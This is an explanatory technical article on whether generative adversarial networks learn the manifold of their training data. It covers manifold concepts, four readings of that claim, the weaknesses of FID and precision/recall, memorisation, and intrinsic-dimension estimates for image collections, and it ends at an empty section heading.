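# Do generative adversarial networks learn the manifold of their training data?

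## What would it mean for a GAN to learn the data manifold?

A generative adversarial network (GAN) is a machine-learning system that makes new examples, most often images, resembling those in its training set. *Generative Adversarial Nets* (Goodfellow, Pouget-Abadie et al., 2014) introduced the design, which trains two neural networks against each other. The generator G turns a short list of random numbers, the latent code z, into an image G(z). The discriminator D takes an image and estimates the probability that it came from the training set rather than the generator. Goodfellow and colleagues compared the generator to a team of counterfeiters and the discriminator to the police, with competition improving both until nobody can tell the false notes from the real ones.

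In mathematical terms the two networks push one quantity in opposite directions:

V(D, G) = E[log D(x)] + E[log(1 − D(G(z)))]

E is the average over real images x in the left-hand term and over random latent codes z in the right-hand term. V is highest when D gives every real image a 1 and every generated image a 0. Training alternates between small changes to D that raise V and small changes to G that lower it. Real images appear only in the left-hand term, which does not depend on G. The generator therefore receives only the discriminator's score for its own output and the direction of change that would improve that score, never the training images themselves. After training, users who only want images keep the generator and discard the discriminator.

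### Manifolds, supports and dimensions

A manifold is a shape that looks flat up close, even if it curves as a whole. The Earth's surface, for example, curves through three-dimensional space, but a town map can treat it as a plane. A manifold's intrinsic dimension is the number of independent directions in which one can move while staying on it. The Earth's surface has intrinsic dimension two, so latitude and longitude are enough to specify a location. A wire bent into a loop has intrinsic dimension one, even though it sits in three-dimensional space.

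The support of a probability distribution is the smallest closed set that contains all its probability. If a tram's position is recorded at random moments of the day, the support is the track, a one-dimensional line through a two-dimensional city. The support is the same whether the tram moves steadily or spends most of the day at the terminus, because it depends only on where the tram can be, not how often it is there.

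A colour image of 256 by 256 pixels consists of 196,608 brightness values, so it is a point in a space with that many dimensions. If photographs of a mug differ only in the angle of the mug and the strength of the light, they lie on a two-dimensional surface in that space. The manifold hypothesis extends this idea to data in general. *Deep Generative Models through the Lens of the Manifold Hypothesis* (Loaiza-Ganem, Ross and colleagues, 2024) gives its simplest form, which is that high-dimensional data often lie on an unknown manifold of lower dimension than the surrounding space. In a looser form, most of the data need only lie close to such a manifold.

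They offer two intuitions for images. Setting every pixel at random would almost never produce a natural image, so natural images are extremely sparse among all possible images. And one can always deform a natural image slightly and still have a natural image, so the set is in some sense smooth. Pope, Zhu and colleagues (2021), in *The Intrinsic Dimension of Images and Its Impact on Learning*, estimated that common image collections have very few dimensions relative to their number of pixels, though this doesn't establish that real images satisfy the hypothesis exactly. Nobody can inspect the data manifold itself because, as *The Data Manifold under the Microscope* (2026) points out, the process that generates realistic data is unknown and the data's intrinsic dimension is uncertain.

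### The set of images a generator can make

The latent codes of GANs are short. Sauer, Schwarz and Geiger (2022), in *StyleGAN-XL*, list 100 numbers for FastGAN, 128 for BigGAN and 512 for StyleGAN. They cut their own model's code to 64, reasoning that 512 numbers were highly redundant and made the start of training harder. *Large Scale GAN Training for High Fidelity Natural Image Synthesis* (2018) reports that BigGAN trained successfully with only 8 in one test.

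A small change to a 64-number code can move the image in at most 64 independent directions, out of 196,608. The Jacobian matrix J(z) holds the rate at which each pixel value changes with each latent number. It has one column per latent number, so its rank (the number of independent directions among the columns) cannot exceed 64 and may well be lower. *On Noise Injection in Generative Adversarial Networks* (2020) points out that rank never rises from one layer of a network to the next, so later layers cannot restore a direction that one layer flattens. StyleGAN-XL expands its code into 512 "style" numbers before it generates the image, but it computes them from the 64 and so gains no dimensions. It also takes a category label, so it has one set of images, with at most 64 dimensions, per category.

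A function with few inputs can still have high-dimensional output. A Peano curve, for example, takes one number as input and passes through every point of a square. *Towards Principled Methods for Training Generative Adversarial Networks* (Arjovsky and Bottou, 2017) proves that this cannot happen with generators that alternate affine maps (multiply by a matrix, add a constant) with standard activation functions. Their outputs lie in a countable union of manifolds, none of higher dimension than the latent code. If the code has fewer dimensions than the image, this union has measure zero, so an image with randomly set pixels has probability zero of being one that the generator can make.

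For the outputs to form a smooth manifold in the strict sense, G must also be smooth, which common activation functions with a kink at zero do not guarantee. Its Jacobian J(z) must have full rank at every code z, so that no direction collapses. Shao, Kumar and Fletcher (2017), in *The Riemannian Geometry of Deep Generative Models*, point out that full rank guarantees only an *immersed* manifold, which may pass through itself. For example, a pen can draw a figure of eight without stopping or turning sharply, but the line looks like an X at the crossing, however close the view. Peng, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Generative Model Inversion Through the Lens of the Manifold Hypothesis*, nonetheless treat a differentiable G with a full-rank Jacobian as enough, and identify the columns of J(z) with the directions along the manifold at G(z).

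To exclude crossings, G must be injective, meaning that different codes always give different images. *Mathematical Foundations of Geometric Deep Learning* (Sáez de Ocáriz Borde and Bronstein, 2025) notes that neural networks are not guaranteed to be injective. Checking the Jacobian at every possible code is also infeasible. Researchers still call the set of all outputs the generator manifold, usually without checking any of these conditions.

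### Four claims in one phrase

In *Intriguing Properties of Modern GANs*, Friedman and Weiss (2024) reject the popular belief that "GANs capture the training data manifold." The phrase can mean at least four things, and whether the belief is wrong depends on which one is meant.

The *sample claim* is that every generated image lies on the data manifold. Anyone who praises a GAN because its faces look real is assuming something like this. The *coverage claim* is that every real image, seen in training or not, lies on the generator manifold, so that some latent code produces it. *Improved Precision and Recall Metric for Assessing Generative Models* (Kynkäänniemi, Karras and colleagues, 2019) describes the goal of generative methods as learning "the manifold of the training data" and measures success with two scores that match these claims. Precision is the probability that a random generated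 image falls within the support of the real images. Recall is the probability that a random real image falls within the support of the generated images.

The *specificity claim* is that images of other kinds lie farther from the generator manifold than images of the training kind. If a GAN is trained on birds, for example, its manifold would lie closer to a new bird image than to a car image. The distance from an image x to the manifold is the smallest value of ‖G(z) − x‖ over all codes z. The claim concerns only the order of these distances, so it can hold for a generator that reproduces no real image exactly.

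The *density claim* is that the generator spreads probability over its manifold in the same way the data distribution does. Friedman and Weiss point out that two images can be equally far from the manifold while much more of the manifold passes near one of them, which is a reason to treat density separately from distance.

The strict density claim is that the generator's distribution equals the data distribution. Equal distributions have equal supports, so the sample and coverage claims follow, as does specificity for any kind of image that lies off the data manifold. These claims do not together imply the density claim. *Diagnosing and Fixing Manifold Overfitting in Deep Generative Models* (2022) shows models that learn the right manifold but the wrong distribution along it, although these models are trained by maximum likelihood, unlike GANs. Precision and recall, as defined above, cannot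 detect that fault. *How Faithful is your Synthetic Data?* (2021) generalises both scores so that they can also be computed on only the most probable part of each distribution, and proves that the new scores are perfect at every setting only if the two densities are equal.

### The claims on a circle

An example with two-pixel images shows how some of these claims can be true while others are false. Suppose the real data are points spread evenly over a circle of radius 1. The data manifold is the circle, and its intrinsic dimension is one. A perfect generator needs only a single latent number z, drawn uniformly between 0 and 1, and places its output on the circle at an angle of 360z degrees. Suppose also that points of another kind are spread evenly over a circle of radius 1.2 with the same centre.

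Generator A uses the angle 180z instead, so it outputs only the upper half of the circle. Generator B uses the correct angles but the wrong radius, 1.1. Generator C outputs the whole circle, with 90% of its probability on one quarter and 10% spread over the other three.

| | A: half the circle | B: radius 1.1 | C: uneven circle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distance from outputs to the data manifold | 0 | 0.1 | 0 |
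| Distance from real points to the generator manifold | 0 to 1.41, mean 0.37 | 0.1 | 0 |
| Distance from the other kind to the generator manifold | 0.2 to 1.56, mean 0.53 | 0.1 | 0.2 |
| Precision and recall | 1 and 0.5 | 0 and 0 | 1 and 1 |
| Sample claim | holds | fails by 0.1 | holds |
| Coverage claim | fails | fails by 0.1 | holds |
| Specificity claim | holds on average only | fails (a tie) | holds |
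| Density claim | fails | fails | fails |

Every output of A lies exactly on the data circle, so nobody could find A's fault by looking at outputs one at a time. The fault shows only when we measure from the real points to the outputs. The real point at the bottom of the circle is √2, or about 1.41, from the nearest output. Ring points are still farther from A's half-circle on average than real points are, 0.53 against 0.37. But this order doesn't hold for every pair of points, because the real point at the bottom is seven times as far from the half-circle as the ring point directly above the top. Sorting single images by their distance would require the order to hold for individual points, not just on average.

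B is harder to judge, because the verdict on samples and coverage depends on how much error one allows, and the verdict on specificity depends on which other kind of data one picks. The real data lie on a circle of radius 1 and B's outputs on a circle of radius 1.1. The circles share no point, so precision and recall are both zero, but every point on one is within 0.1 of the other, so B would pass on samples and coverage with a tolerance of 0.1. B fails on specificity when the other kind lies at radius 1.2, because B's outputs are equally far from that ring and from the real data. If the other kind lay at radius 2, B would separate the two easily, with distances of 0.9 to the other kind and 0.1 to the real data. If it lay at radius 1.15, it would be closer to B's outputs than the real data are.

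Practical estimates of precision and recall allow some error because they approximate each support from a finite number of samples. But that does not settle cases like B. *Emergent Asymmetry of Precision and Recall for Measuring Fidelity and Diversity* (2023) compares sphere-shaped supports just outside and just inside the real one, at equal distance from it, and finds that their scores differ greatly in high dimensions.

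C passes every test that uses distance, but its outputs have the wrong frequencies. About 900 of 1,000 outputs fall on a quarter of the circle, where 250 would fall if they matched the data distribution. A and B also fail the density claim in its strict form, because each spreads its outputs evenly over the wrong set.

None of the three shows coverage without sample quality. A generator that outputs the whole circle and some stray points would, with full recall and partial precision. *Distributional Evaluation of Generative Models via Relative Density Ratio* (2025) labels this case hallucination.

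### Training images, new images and the manifold behind them

We know the data manifold in the circle example, but with photographs we have only samples from it. Testing a generator on the training images, testing it on new images and making a claim about the manifold are different things. Suppose the training set is 100 points evenly spaced on the circle. A generator that had memorised them would reproduce every training point exactly, but new real points would lie up to 0.03 from its outputs, and those outputs would form 100 separate points, a set of dimension zero. Another generator might draw a curve whose radius at angle θ is 1 + 0.5 sin²(50θ). This curve also passes through all 100 training points, but it reaches a radius of 1.5 between each pair of neighbours, so many of its outputs are far from the data.

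Reproducing the training images is therefore weak evidence for any of the four claims. If a GAN fails to reproduce them, that is stronger evidence against coverage, because training images are real images too. New images test coverage more fairly, but they are still isolated points, and we can only infer what lies between them.

Geophysicists who use generative networks to describe rock structures make the same distinction. In *Bayesian Inversion Beyond the Generator's Range*, Roy, Zhao and Curtis (2026) use different symbols for the true geological manifold and the one a network has learned. They attribute the gap between the two to training errors, the limited length of the latent code and training examples that represent the Earth imperfectly. Their networks are autoencoders, which learn by compressing and rebuilding examples, but each of these causes can also affect a GAN. They also doubt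 that the true Earth lies on the geological manifold at all. In their view, the manifold captures general patterns that a geologist would recognise, while actual structures fill a space of far higher dimension around it.

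## Why do many researchers believe that GANs learn it?

The belief rests partly on a proof by Goodfellow and colleagues that adversarial training has its optimum where the generator's distribution equals the data distribution. Most of the confidence came later, from results with trained generators. Small changes to the latent code produced sensible changes in the image, and GANs scored increasingly well on the standard tests of image quality and variety.

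### Walking through the latent space

Radford, Metz and Chintala (2015) introduced DCGAN in *Unsupervised Representation Learning with Deep Convolutional Generative Adversarial Networks*. DCGAN turns 100 random numbers into an image of 64 by 64 pixels. They trained one on about three million photographs of bedrooms, picked nine random latent codes and moved in small steps from each code to the next. Every image along the way looked plausibly like a bedroom. In one sequence, a room without a window slowly gained a giant one, and in another, something like a television turned into a window. They argued that sharp transitions would have suggested that the generator had memorised its training images.

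Radford and colleagues also did arithmetic with the latent codes of a DCGAN trained on faces. Researchers had already found that the vectors language models use for words roughly satisfy equations such as king − man + woman ≈ queen. Radford and colleagues averaged the codes of three generated faces that shared a visual feature, added and subtracted such averages, and got faces with the expected combination of features. Codes of single faces gave unstable results, and the same arithmetic on pixels gave only noisy overlaps. They also computed a "turn" direction from the averaged codes of faces looking left and faces looking right. Moving a random code along this direction reliably turned the head.

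A year later, Zhu, Krähenbühl and colleagues (2016), in *Generative Visual Manipulation on the Natural Image Manifold*, built a photo editor based on this belief. They assumed that all natural images lie on an ideal manifold, and used the set of all outputs G(z) to approximate it. To edit a photograph of a shoe, their program finds the latent code whose output is closest to the photograph, then adjusts the code until the output fits the user's brush strokes. Ordinary editing tools let a user drag a shoe into an unrealistic shape, but this program's outputs always stay on the generator manifold. If that manifold contains only realistic shoes, every edit looks realistic.

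Their measurements gave the belief some support. A generator trained on shoes reproduced new shoe photographs with an average error of 0.140, measured by combining differences in pixels and in features from a classifier. Its error was higher for handbags (0.398) and shirts (0.451), as the specificity claim predicts. Part of the gap may arise because handbags are harder to reproduce in general, since even the generator trained on handbags had an error of 0.242 on them. This explains less of the gap for shirts, because the generator trained on shirts had an error of 0.184 on them.

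Other results in the same work are evidence against this belief. The generated shoe lacked details of the photographed one, so the program had to measure how the generated image changed during editing and apply that change to the original photograph. Zhu and colleagues also had online workers judge whether images looked realistic, and the workers said yes to 91.5% of real photographs but only 14.3% of DCGAN outputs. Although the editor worked, most of the images its generator could make were visibly off the natural image manifold.

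### The geometry of latent codes

Later GANs made far better images, and their latent spaces turned out to have a regular structure. Wang and Ponce (2021), in *The Geometry of Deep Generative Image Models and Its Applications*, measured how fast the picture changes as the code moves in each direction. For the size of a change they used LPIPS, a distance between images computed from neural-network features and meant to follow human judgement. If J(z) is the Jacobian of those features with respect to the latent code, the matrix

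H(z) = J(z)ᵀ J(z)

gives the squared size of the change for a small step v as vᵀH(z)v. The eigenvectors of H(z) with the largest eigenvalues are the directions in which the picture changes fastest.

Across seven kinds of GAN, from DCGAN to StyleGAN2, the eigenvalues spanned five to ten orders of magnitude, and a few directions accounted for most of the visible change. In BigGAN the top directions changed which way an animal's head pointed, its size and how close it was, while lower ones changed the background or the shading. These directions were also much the same from one code to another. When Wang and Ponce applied the eigenvectors from one code at another, the effects correlated at 0.93 on average in BigGAN (on a log scale), though only at 0.64 to 0.73 for the input codes of the two StyleGANs. Of the 185 people who viewed the changes, 93.5% noticed one along the top directions and 48.5%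 along the bottom ones, although the steps along the top directions were five to ten times smaller.

Two observations suggest that the structure comes from training and data. BigGAN's eigenvalues became more even when Wang and Ponce shuffled its weights, so the architecture alone does not explain the original unevenness. Different GANs trained on similar collections of faces also had top directions with the same meanings, such as head direction, gender and age. Wang and Ponce measured only the generator manifold. They suggest that its few dominant directions may reveal the intrinsic dimension of the data manifold, but only "assuming that a well-trained GAN faithfully represents the data distribution".

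### What a smooth path proves

Standard generators are continuous functions, so a small enough step in the code makes a small change in the image. The absence of jumps is therefore weak evidence, although a generator that had stored separate images would probably have to switch between them very quickly. The realistic appearance of the images in between is stronger evidence. It supports the sample claim, at least along the paths people have looked at and as far as the human eye can tell, and it counts against the idea that the generator stores only isolated training images.

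Smooth interpolation provides almost no evidence of coverage, because both ends of the path are usually the generator's own outputs. In the circle example, a walk through generator A's latent codes is smooth and stays on the data circle, but it never comes near the lower half, which A cannot produce. Generator C would do equally well despite its uneven frequencies. Measuring coverage or density requires starting from the real images, which the standard scores are meant to do.

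### Fréchet Inception Distance

The most widely used score is the Fréchet Inception Distance (FID), which Heusel and colleagues introduced in 2017. To compute it, researchers feed real and generated images, usually 50,000 of each, to Inception-v3, a network trained to sort photographs into the 1,000 categories of the ImageNet collection. Near its end the network represents each image by 2,048 numbers, called features. The real images become one cloud of points in this feature space and the generated images another. Thanh-Tung and Tran (2020), in *Toward a Generalization Metric for Deep Generative Models*, give the formula for comparing the clouds:

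FID = ‖μᵣ − μ_g‖² + Tr(Σᵣ + Σ_g − 2(Σᵣ Σ_g)^½)

Here μᵣ and μ_g are the average feature vectors of the real and generated images, Σᵣ and Σ_g are their covariance matrices, and Tr is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries. With a single feature, the formula reduces to the squared difference of the means plus the squared difference of the standard deviations. If the real images have mean 5 and standard deviation 2 and the generated ones have mean 6 and standard deviation 1, FID is 1 + 1 = 2.

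A lower FID is better, and an FID of 0 means that the two clouds have the same centre and the same spread in every direction, though they can still differ in other ways. FID also combines quality and variety in one number. Kynkäänniemi and colleagues compared several versions of StyleGAN and found that one with good, fairly varied faces had about the same FID as one whose faces were varied but nearly all broken. BigGAN's images of lemons and broccoli had good FIDs even though they missed much of the variation among the real photographs.

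### Precision and recall

Kynkäänniemi and colleagues estimate both manifolds to separate the two qualities. They take 50,000 real and 50,000 generated images and convert each to a feature vector with VGG-16, another image classifier. Around every real vector they draw a ball that just reaches its k-th nearest neighbour among the other real vectors, usually with k = 3. Together, these balls approximate the manifold of real images, and balls drawn the same way around the generated vectors approximate the generator manifold. Precision is the share of generated images that fall inside at least one real ball, and recall is the share of real images that fall inside at least one generated ball.

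A small example uses one feature, four real images, four generated images and k = 1. The real images lie at 0, 1, 2 and 3. Each is at distance 1 from its nearest neighbour, so the real balls have radius 1 and together cover −1 to 4. The generated images lie at 2, 2.5, 3 and 6. The balls around 2, 2.5 and 3 have radius 0.5, and the one around 6 has radius 3, so together they cover 1.5 to 9. Three of the four generated images are inside the real balls, so precision is 0.75. The real images at 2 and 3 are inside the generated balls and those at 0 and 1 are not, so recall is 0.5.

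Kynkäänniemi and colleagues interpret recall as the fraction of the training set that the generator can reproduce, so a high recall looks like evidence that a GAN has learned the manifold.

They also used the balls to test interpolation. StyleGAN converts its random input into a second latent code before it makes the image, and the test interpolated between these second codes. They discarded the larger half of the balls, chose a million codes whose images fell inside the remaining real balls, and joined the codes in pairs by 500,000 straight paths. They counted a path as straying if more than a quarter of its images were clearly outside the balls. Only 2.4% of the paths strayed. This is much stronger evidence than a few bedroom sequences judged by eye, but it is still only about samples, and it depends on the balls approximating the real manifold well.

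### How well do strong GANs score?

Modern GANs do very well on these tests. Friedman and Weiss list an FID of 1.94 on ImageNet for StyleGAN-XL, against 8.54 for BigGAN. They think such scores partly explain the belief. If a GAN has low FID and high recall, researchers consider it free of mode collapse, the failure in which a generator makes only a few kinds of image, and so suppose that it covers the full support of the data.

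GANs have since lost much of their popularity to diffusion models, which make an image by removing noise over many steps, but GANs' scores have remained competitive. *The GAN is dead; long live the GAN!* (Huang, Gokaslan and colleagues, 2025) presented a simplified design called R3GAN. In an ordinary GAN, the discriminator judges real and generated images separately, so the generator can succeed by pushing all its outputs just past one boundary, even if they are alike. R3GAN's discriminator judges each generated image relative to a real one, which maintains a boundary near every real image and makes the generator less likely to leave some of them out. Two penalties on the discriminator's slope, one at real images and one at generated ones, keep training stable.

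Huang and colleagues report these results:

| Images | R3GAN, FID | StyleGAN-XL, FID | Best diffusion model compared, FID | R3GAN, recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 (small photographs) | 1.96 | 1.85 | 2.48 | 0.57 |
| FFHQ faces, 64 pixels | 1.95 | not given | 2.39 | 0.53 |
| FFHQ faces, 256 pixels | 2.75 | 2.19 | 4.98 | 0.49 |
| ImageNet, 32 pixels | 1.27 | 1.10 | 2.87 | 0.63 |
| ImageNet, 64 pixels | 2.09 | 1.52 | 2.23 | 0.59 |

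R3GAN has higher recall than earlier GANs such as StyleGAN-XL, which reaches 0.47 on CIFAR-10, and StyleGAN2, which reaches 0.43 on the larger face images. On ImageNet at 64 pixels, many diffusion models have slightly higher recall than R3GAN, at about 0.63.

The team also counted kinds of image directly, using Stacked MNIST. Each image in this dataset combines three handwritten digits, which gives 1,000 possible combinations, and a digit classifier identifies which ones a generator produces. DCGAN produced 99, StyleGAN2 940 and R3GAN all 1,000. In a smaller network, switching from the ordinary loss to the relative one raised the count from 693 to 1,000. This is good evidence that a GAN need not leave out whole categories. The coverage claim requires much more, since a generator can produce every combination of digits without being able to produce every way of writing them.

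StyleGAN-XL's lead in the table may overstate its image quality, because its discriminator and FID both use classifiers trained on ImageNet. Huang and colleagues cite earlier work in which this kind of overlap lowered FID without making the images look better to people.

### From a good score to a manifold

Memorisation is the simplest way to get a good score without learning a manifold. Thanh-Tung and Tran point out that a generator that outputs exactly its training images gets a perfect or nearly perfect score on FID, precision and recall. For precision and recall, a generator needs to store only the two training images that are farthest apart. With k = 1, the ball around each of these images reaches the other, and no two training images are farther apart, so every training image is inside. Recall on the training set is therefore 1, and precision is also 1 because both outputs are real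 images.

A good FID is harder to get by memorizing images, but a fairly small set is enough. Vashist, Santhosh and colleagues (2026), in *The Fault in Our Metrics*, drew random subsets of ImageNet and scored them as if a generator had made them. FID was 4.13 for 10,000 images (less than 1% of the collection), 1.37 for 30,000 and 0.85 for 50,000. A generator that could only reproduce 50,000 stored photographs would therefore beat StyleGAN-XL's 1.94, although the two figures come from different evaluations. An FID below 2 does not rule out that StyleGAN-XL works this way, but there is no sign that it does, and the interpolation results count against it.

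The scores meant to detect memorisation do not settle the question either. Stein, Cresswell and colleagues (2023), in *Exposing flaws of generative model evaluation metrics*, found memorised images in the output of several models, especially those trained on CIFAR-10. They also found that no existing score could distinguish memorisation from other faults such as reduced variety.

#### Features leave out detail

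All these scores compare features rather than images. Inception-v3 reduces a 256×256 colour image from 196,608 numbers to 2,048, and its training did not require it to keep information that does not help to name the object in the picture. Two quite different photographs of the same kind of bird can therefore have similar features.

Kynkäänniemi and colleagues chose these features for precision and recall deliberately. They also tried features that preserve more of the spatial arrangement, but these worked considerably worse, presumably because even 50,000 images rarely include a near-exact match for any given image. Recall therefore counts a real photograph as covered when the generator makes images with broadly similar content. The coverage claim requires that some latent code produce that exact photograph, which recall doesn't show.

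The choice of features can also favour one type of model, and it explains some of the GANs' excellent scores. Stein and colleagues generated images with 41 models of several types and showed them, mixed with real ones, to more than 1,000 paid participants, who had to say which were real. None of the existing scores followed the participants' judgements closely. Diffusion models fooled people most often on three of the four image collections and did about as well as GANs on the fourth, but GANs often had the better FID. Inception-v3 was part of the cause. On photographs of faces, the regions that affected FID most were typically outside the face. When Stein and colleagues replaced Inception-v3 with DINOv2, a network trained without category labels, the disagreement with human judgement went away.

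#### The balls are thick

The balls used to approximate a manifold have thickness, which the manifold itself lacks. *Rarity Score* (2022) notes that an isolated generated image gets a very large ball, which can inflate recall. Suppose we move the bad output in the small example above from 6 to −3. Its nearest neighbour is the output at 2, so its ball now has radius 5 and covers everything from −8 to 2. This includes the real images at 0 and 1, which were previously missed, so recall rises from 0.5 to 1. The generator has not improved, since its bad output is still bad and the output nearest to each of those two images is still the one at 2.

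Vashist and colleagues describe a case where all the scores fail at once. They place five real points at the corners of one pentagon and five generated points at the corners of another. The two sets share no points, but precision and recall are both 1, and the Fréchet distance is 0 because the means and covariances match.

They found a similar effect with photographs. They added increasing noise to compressed versions of 5,000 images, decoded them, and compared the visibly damaged results with the originals. Precision and recall were 1.00 at every noise level. This is a somewhat unfair test of the scores because, unlike a newly generated image, each damaged image is right next to its own original in feature space. Even so, it shows that an image can be well inside the balls but visibly off the manifold.

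Another of their results makes recall hard to read as the percentage of real images that a generator can produce. When they compared real ImageNet photographs with other real ImageNet photographs, using k = 1, recall was about 0.5, and it stayed there as the set standing in for the generator grew from 10,000 to 50,000 images. Vashist and colleagues attribute this to oversized balls. But half of the real images fell outside the balls, and balls shrink as a set becomes denser, which would also keep recall level. A flawless generator would have scored about 0.5 in this test, so R3GAN's recall of 0.57 on CIFAR-10 does not mean that it can reproduce 57% of the photographs, or that it misses the other 43%.

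Researchers have proposed several fixes, but none has solved the problem. Räisä, van Breugel and van der Schaar (2025), in *Position*, tested six pairs of quality and variety scores with 14 simple checks on artificial data. In one check, the real points lie on a sphere and the generated points lie on a ring-shaped surface that surrounds it without touching it. In another, the real data form two clusters and the generator covers both with one wide blob. Every score failed many of the checks. The checks tested the scores and not any GAN, so they do not show that a particular generator's good scores are wrong, but they do mean that good scores are not enough to conclude that the generator has learned the manifold.

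Friedman and Weiss tested that conclusion on GANs with excellent scores, including StyleGAN-XL, by searching for latent codes that would reproduce the training images. For most images, they found none.

### The assumption today

The belief has persisted despite these criticisms. In *Blind Image Restoration*, Bar, Mor Yosef and colleagues (2026) describe a method that repairs damaged images by moving them towards the manifold of clean ones. When explaining the theory, they write that many generative networks are based on the assumption that images lie on a low-dimensional manifold, and that the generator in a GAN "explicitly" models it. Their method uses an autoencoder, so its results do not depend on whether GANs do this.

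Smith, Torp and Breuer (2026) are more careful in *Adaptive Model Inversion Attacks Generalize a Privacy-Robustness Tradeoff*, where they study attacks that use a GAN to reconstruct the faces a classifier was trained on. They discuss one theory about the generator manifold and another about the data manifold, and note that being close to one is not the same as being close to the other.

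## Do real images lie on a low-dimensional manifold, and do GANs match its dimension and shape?

A GAN can learn the data manifold only if real images lie on or near one. Schulte and Rügamer (2026), in *Rethinking Intrinsic Dimension Estimation in Neural Representations*, write that this assumption, the manifold hypothesis, "remains debated", although many researchers credit it with part of deep learning's success. Loaiza-Ganem and colleagues give an indirect theoretical argument for it. Under standard assumptions, the number of examples needed to learn a distribution grows exponentially with the number of dimensions. Nobody could collect enough images to learn an arbitrary distribution in 196,608 dimensions, yet generative models make convincing images. If images lie on or near a manifold, the number of examples needed depends on the manifold's dimension instead, which would explain why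 the models succeed.

Other kinds of structure could also explain it. *Dimension-independent rates for structured neural density estimation* (2024) cites a finding that 3 by 3 pixel blocks from natural images lie close to a two-dimensional manifold, but proposes treating distant pixels as independent. The dimensions of independent parts add up, so if a photograph had 100 independent parts that each varied in two ways, the whole photograph would need 200 dimensions. A model could still learn such images easily by learning the parts separately.

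### Measuring dimension with nearest neighbours

Most measurements of intrinsic dimension use the distances between neighbouring data points. *Estimating the intrinsic dimension of datasets by a minimal neighborhood information* (2018) describes the two-nearest-neighbour method (TwoNN), which needs only the distances r₁ and r₂ from each point to its nearest and second-nearest neighbours. If the data have even density at this scale, the nearest neighbour is equally likely to be anywhere in the ball of radius r₂ around the point. The chance that it is less than halfway out is the fraction of the volume within half that radius, which is 1/2 on a line, 1/4 on a flat surface and 1/2ᵈ in d dimensions. In high dimensions almost all the volume is near the edge, so the two distances are nearly equal.

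The same reasoning works for any ratio μ = r₂/r₁. The share of points with a ratio above μ is μ⁻ᵈ. If P(μ) is the share with a ratio of at most μ, solving for d gives the formula in *Intrinsic Dimension Correlation* (2024):

d = −ln(1 − P(μ)) / ln μ

To estimate d, researchers plot −ln(1 − P(μ)) against ln μ for all the points and take the slope of the best straight line through the origin. *Patnaik-Pearson intrinsic dimension for internal representations of neural networks* (2026) gives a shortcut that uses only the median ratio, where P is 0.5 and so d = ln 2 / ln μ. Suppose five points have ratios of 1.1, 1.2, 1.41, 1.9 and 3. The median is 1.41, and ln 2 / ln 1.41 is about 2, which suggests that the points lie on a surface.

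The method becomes more sensitive to small errors as the dimension rises. The median ratio is 1.031 for 23 dimensions and 1.027 for 26, so a slight distortion of the distances changes the estimated dimension considerably.

### Estimates for image collections

Pope and colleagues used a related method that compares the distance to the k-th nearest neighbour with the distances to all the closer ones. TwoNN is the special case k = 2. They obtained these estimates:

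| Images | Estimate with k = 3 | Estimate with k = 20 |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST (handwritten digits) | 7 | 13 |
| SVHN (house numbers) | 9 | 19 |
| CIFAR-100 (small photographs) | 11 | 23 |
| CelebA (faces) | 9 | 26 |
| CIFAR-10 (small photographs) | 13 | 26 |
| MS-COCO (everyday scenes) | 22 | 36 |
| ImageNet | 26 | 43 |

Each ImageNet photograph had 150,528 brightness values, thousands of times more than even the highest dimension estimate. The order of the collections is also plausible, with digits lowest and varied photographs highest.

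To check the method on images of known dimension, they used a BigGAN with 128 latent numbers. They fixed most of these at zero and let the rest vary, which puts an upper limit on the dimension of the output. For 10,000 generated images of basenji dogs, the results were:

| Latent numbers free to vary | Estimate with k = 3 | Estimate with k = 20 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.1 | 2.2 |
| 4 | 2.6 | 5.5 |
| 8 | 6.1 | 11.8 |
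| 16 | 10.5 | 19.0 |
| 32 | 16.0 | 27.9 |
| 64 | 20.0 | 31.9 |
| 128 | 20.0 | 31.3 |

The estimates are roughly right up to 16 but stop rising at 64. The generator may be part of the reason, since Wang and Ponce found that a few latent directions account for most of the visible change in a GAN's images. But a second check by Pope and colleagues, which used noise instead of a generator, suggests that the estimator itself gives low values. They added random noise with 256 dimensions to CIFAR-10 photographs, so the true dimension was at least 256, but the estimate with k = 5 rose only from 21 to 28. With 2,560 dimensions of noise, it reached 197. They attribute the low estimates to having too few images, and add that the distances between images may still have depended mostly on ordinary differences between the photographs.

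Photographs therefore seem to vary in far fewer ways than noise does, but an estimate of 26 does not rule out a true dimension of 100 or more. The estimate also depends on the method. On CIFAR-10, four methods that Pope and colleagues tried gave dimensions of 7, 11, 21 and 96. The 11 came from TwoNN, which they considered unreliable because it gave handwritten digits a higher dimension (15) than the photographs.

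Schulte and Rügamer found that on artificial manifolds, estimates from both TwoNN and the method Pope and colleagues used fall further below the true dimension as it increases. Researchers often respond by treating estimates as lower bounds and comparing only their relative size. Schulte and Rügamer tested such comparisons on the layers of neural networks. They prove that a layer cannot raise the dimension of the data passing through it if it can stretch distances only by a limited factor, as in most networks. But the estimates rise in the early layers of image classifiers, so even the comparison between layers is wrong. In the language models they examined most closely, the error arose because points moved apart by similar amounts, which pushed the ratios of their distances towards 1. They did not study raw photographs, but the same error could affect a comparison between photographs and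 a GAN's images.

### One manifold or many?

A single dimension estimate for a whole collection also hides differences between its categories. A handwritten 1 can vary in fewer ways than an 8, so the two digits might lie on manifolds of different dimensions. In *Verifying the Union of Manifolds Hypothesis for Image Data* (2022), Brown, Caterini and colleagues estimated the dimension of each category separately. The estimates varied widely between categories in five of the six collections they tested; the exception was SVHN. They concluded that images lie on several separate manifolds of different dimensions.

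Brown and colleagues tested indirectly whether the data lie in separate pieces. A continuous generator with a connected set of latent codes cannot produce separate pieces, so if the data are separated, one model per category should do better than one model for everything. They compared the two with equal computation, using autoencoders instead of GANs. Splitting by category improved FID from 19.1 to 13.5 on MNIST and from 146.7 to 133.3 on CIFAR-10. Random splits worsened it on both, so the gain did not come just from having more models. The evidence is weaker on SVHN, where the random split had the better average, and on CIFAR-100, where splitting by category worsened FID from 145 to 210. Brown and colleagues attribute the CIFAR-100 result to having too few images per category. They also accept that some categories may overlap, such as 1s and 7s.

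One of their side experiments shows that a single estimate can be misleading. They generated 64,000 images of golden retrievers with a BigGAN that had 120 latent numbers, and another 64,000 with all but one of those numbers fixed. The estimates were 22 for the varied images and 3 for the others. The estimate for the two sets together was 5, far below the midpoint of 12.5, because the formula averages the inverses of the local dimensions, and the average of 1/22 and 1/3 is about 1/5. Pope and colleagues used the same formula, so the simplest images in a collection may have pulled their estimates down.

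### Sensor noise and the need for a tolerance

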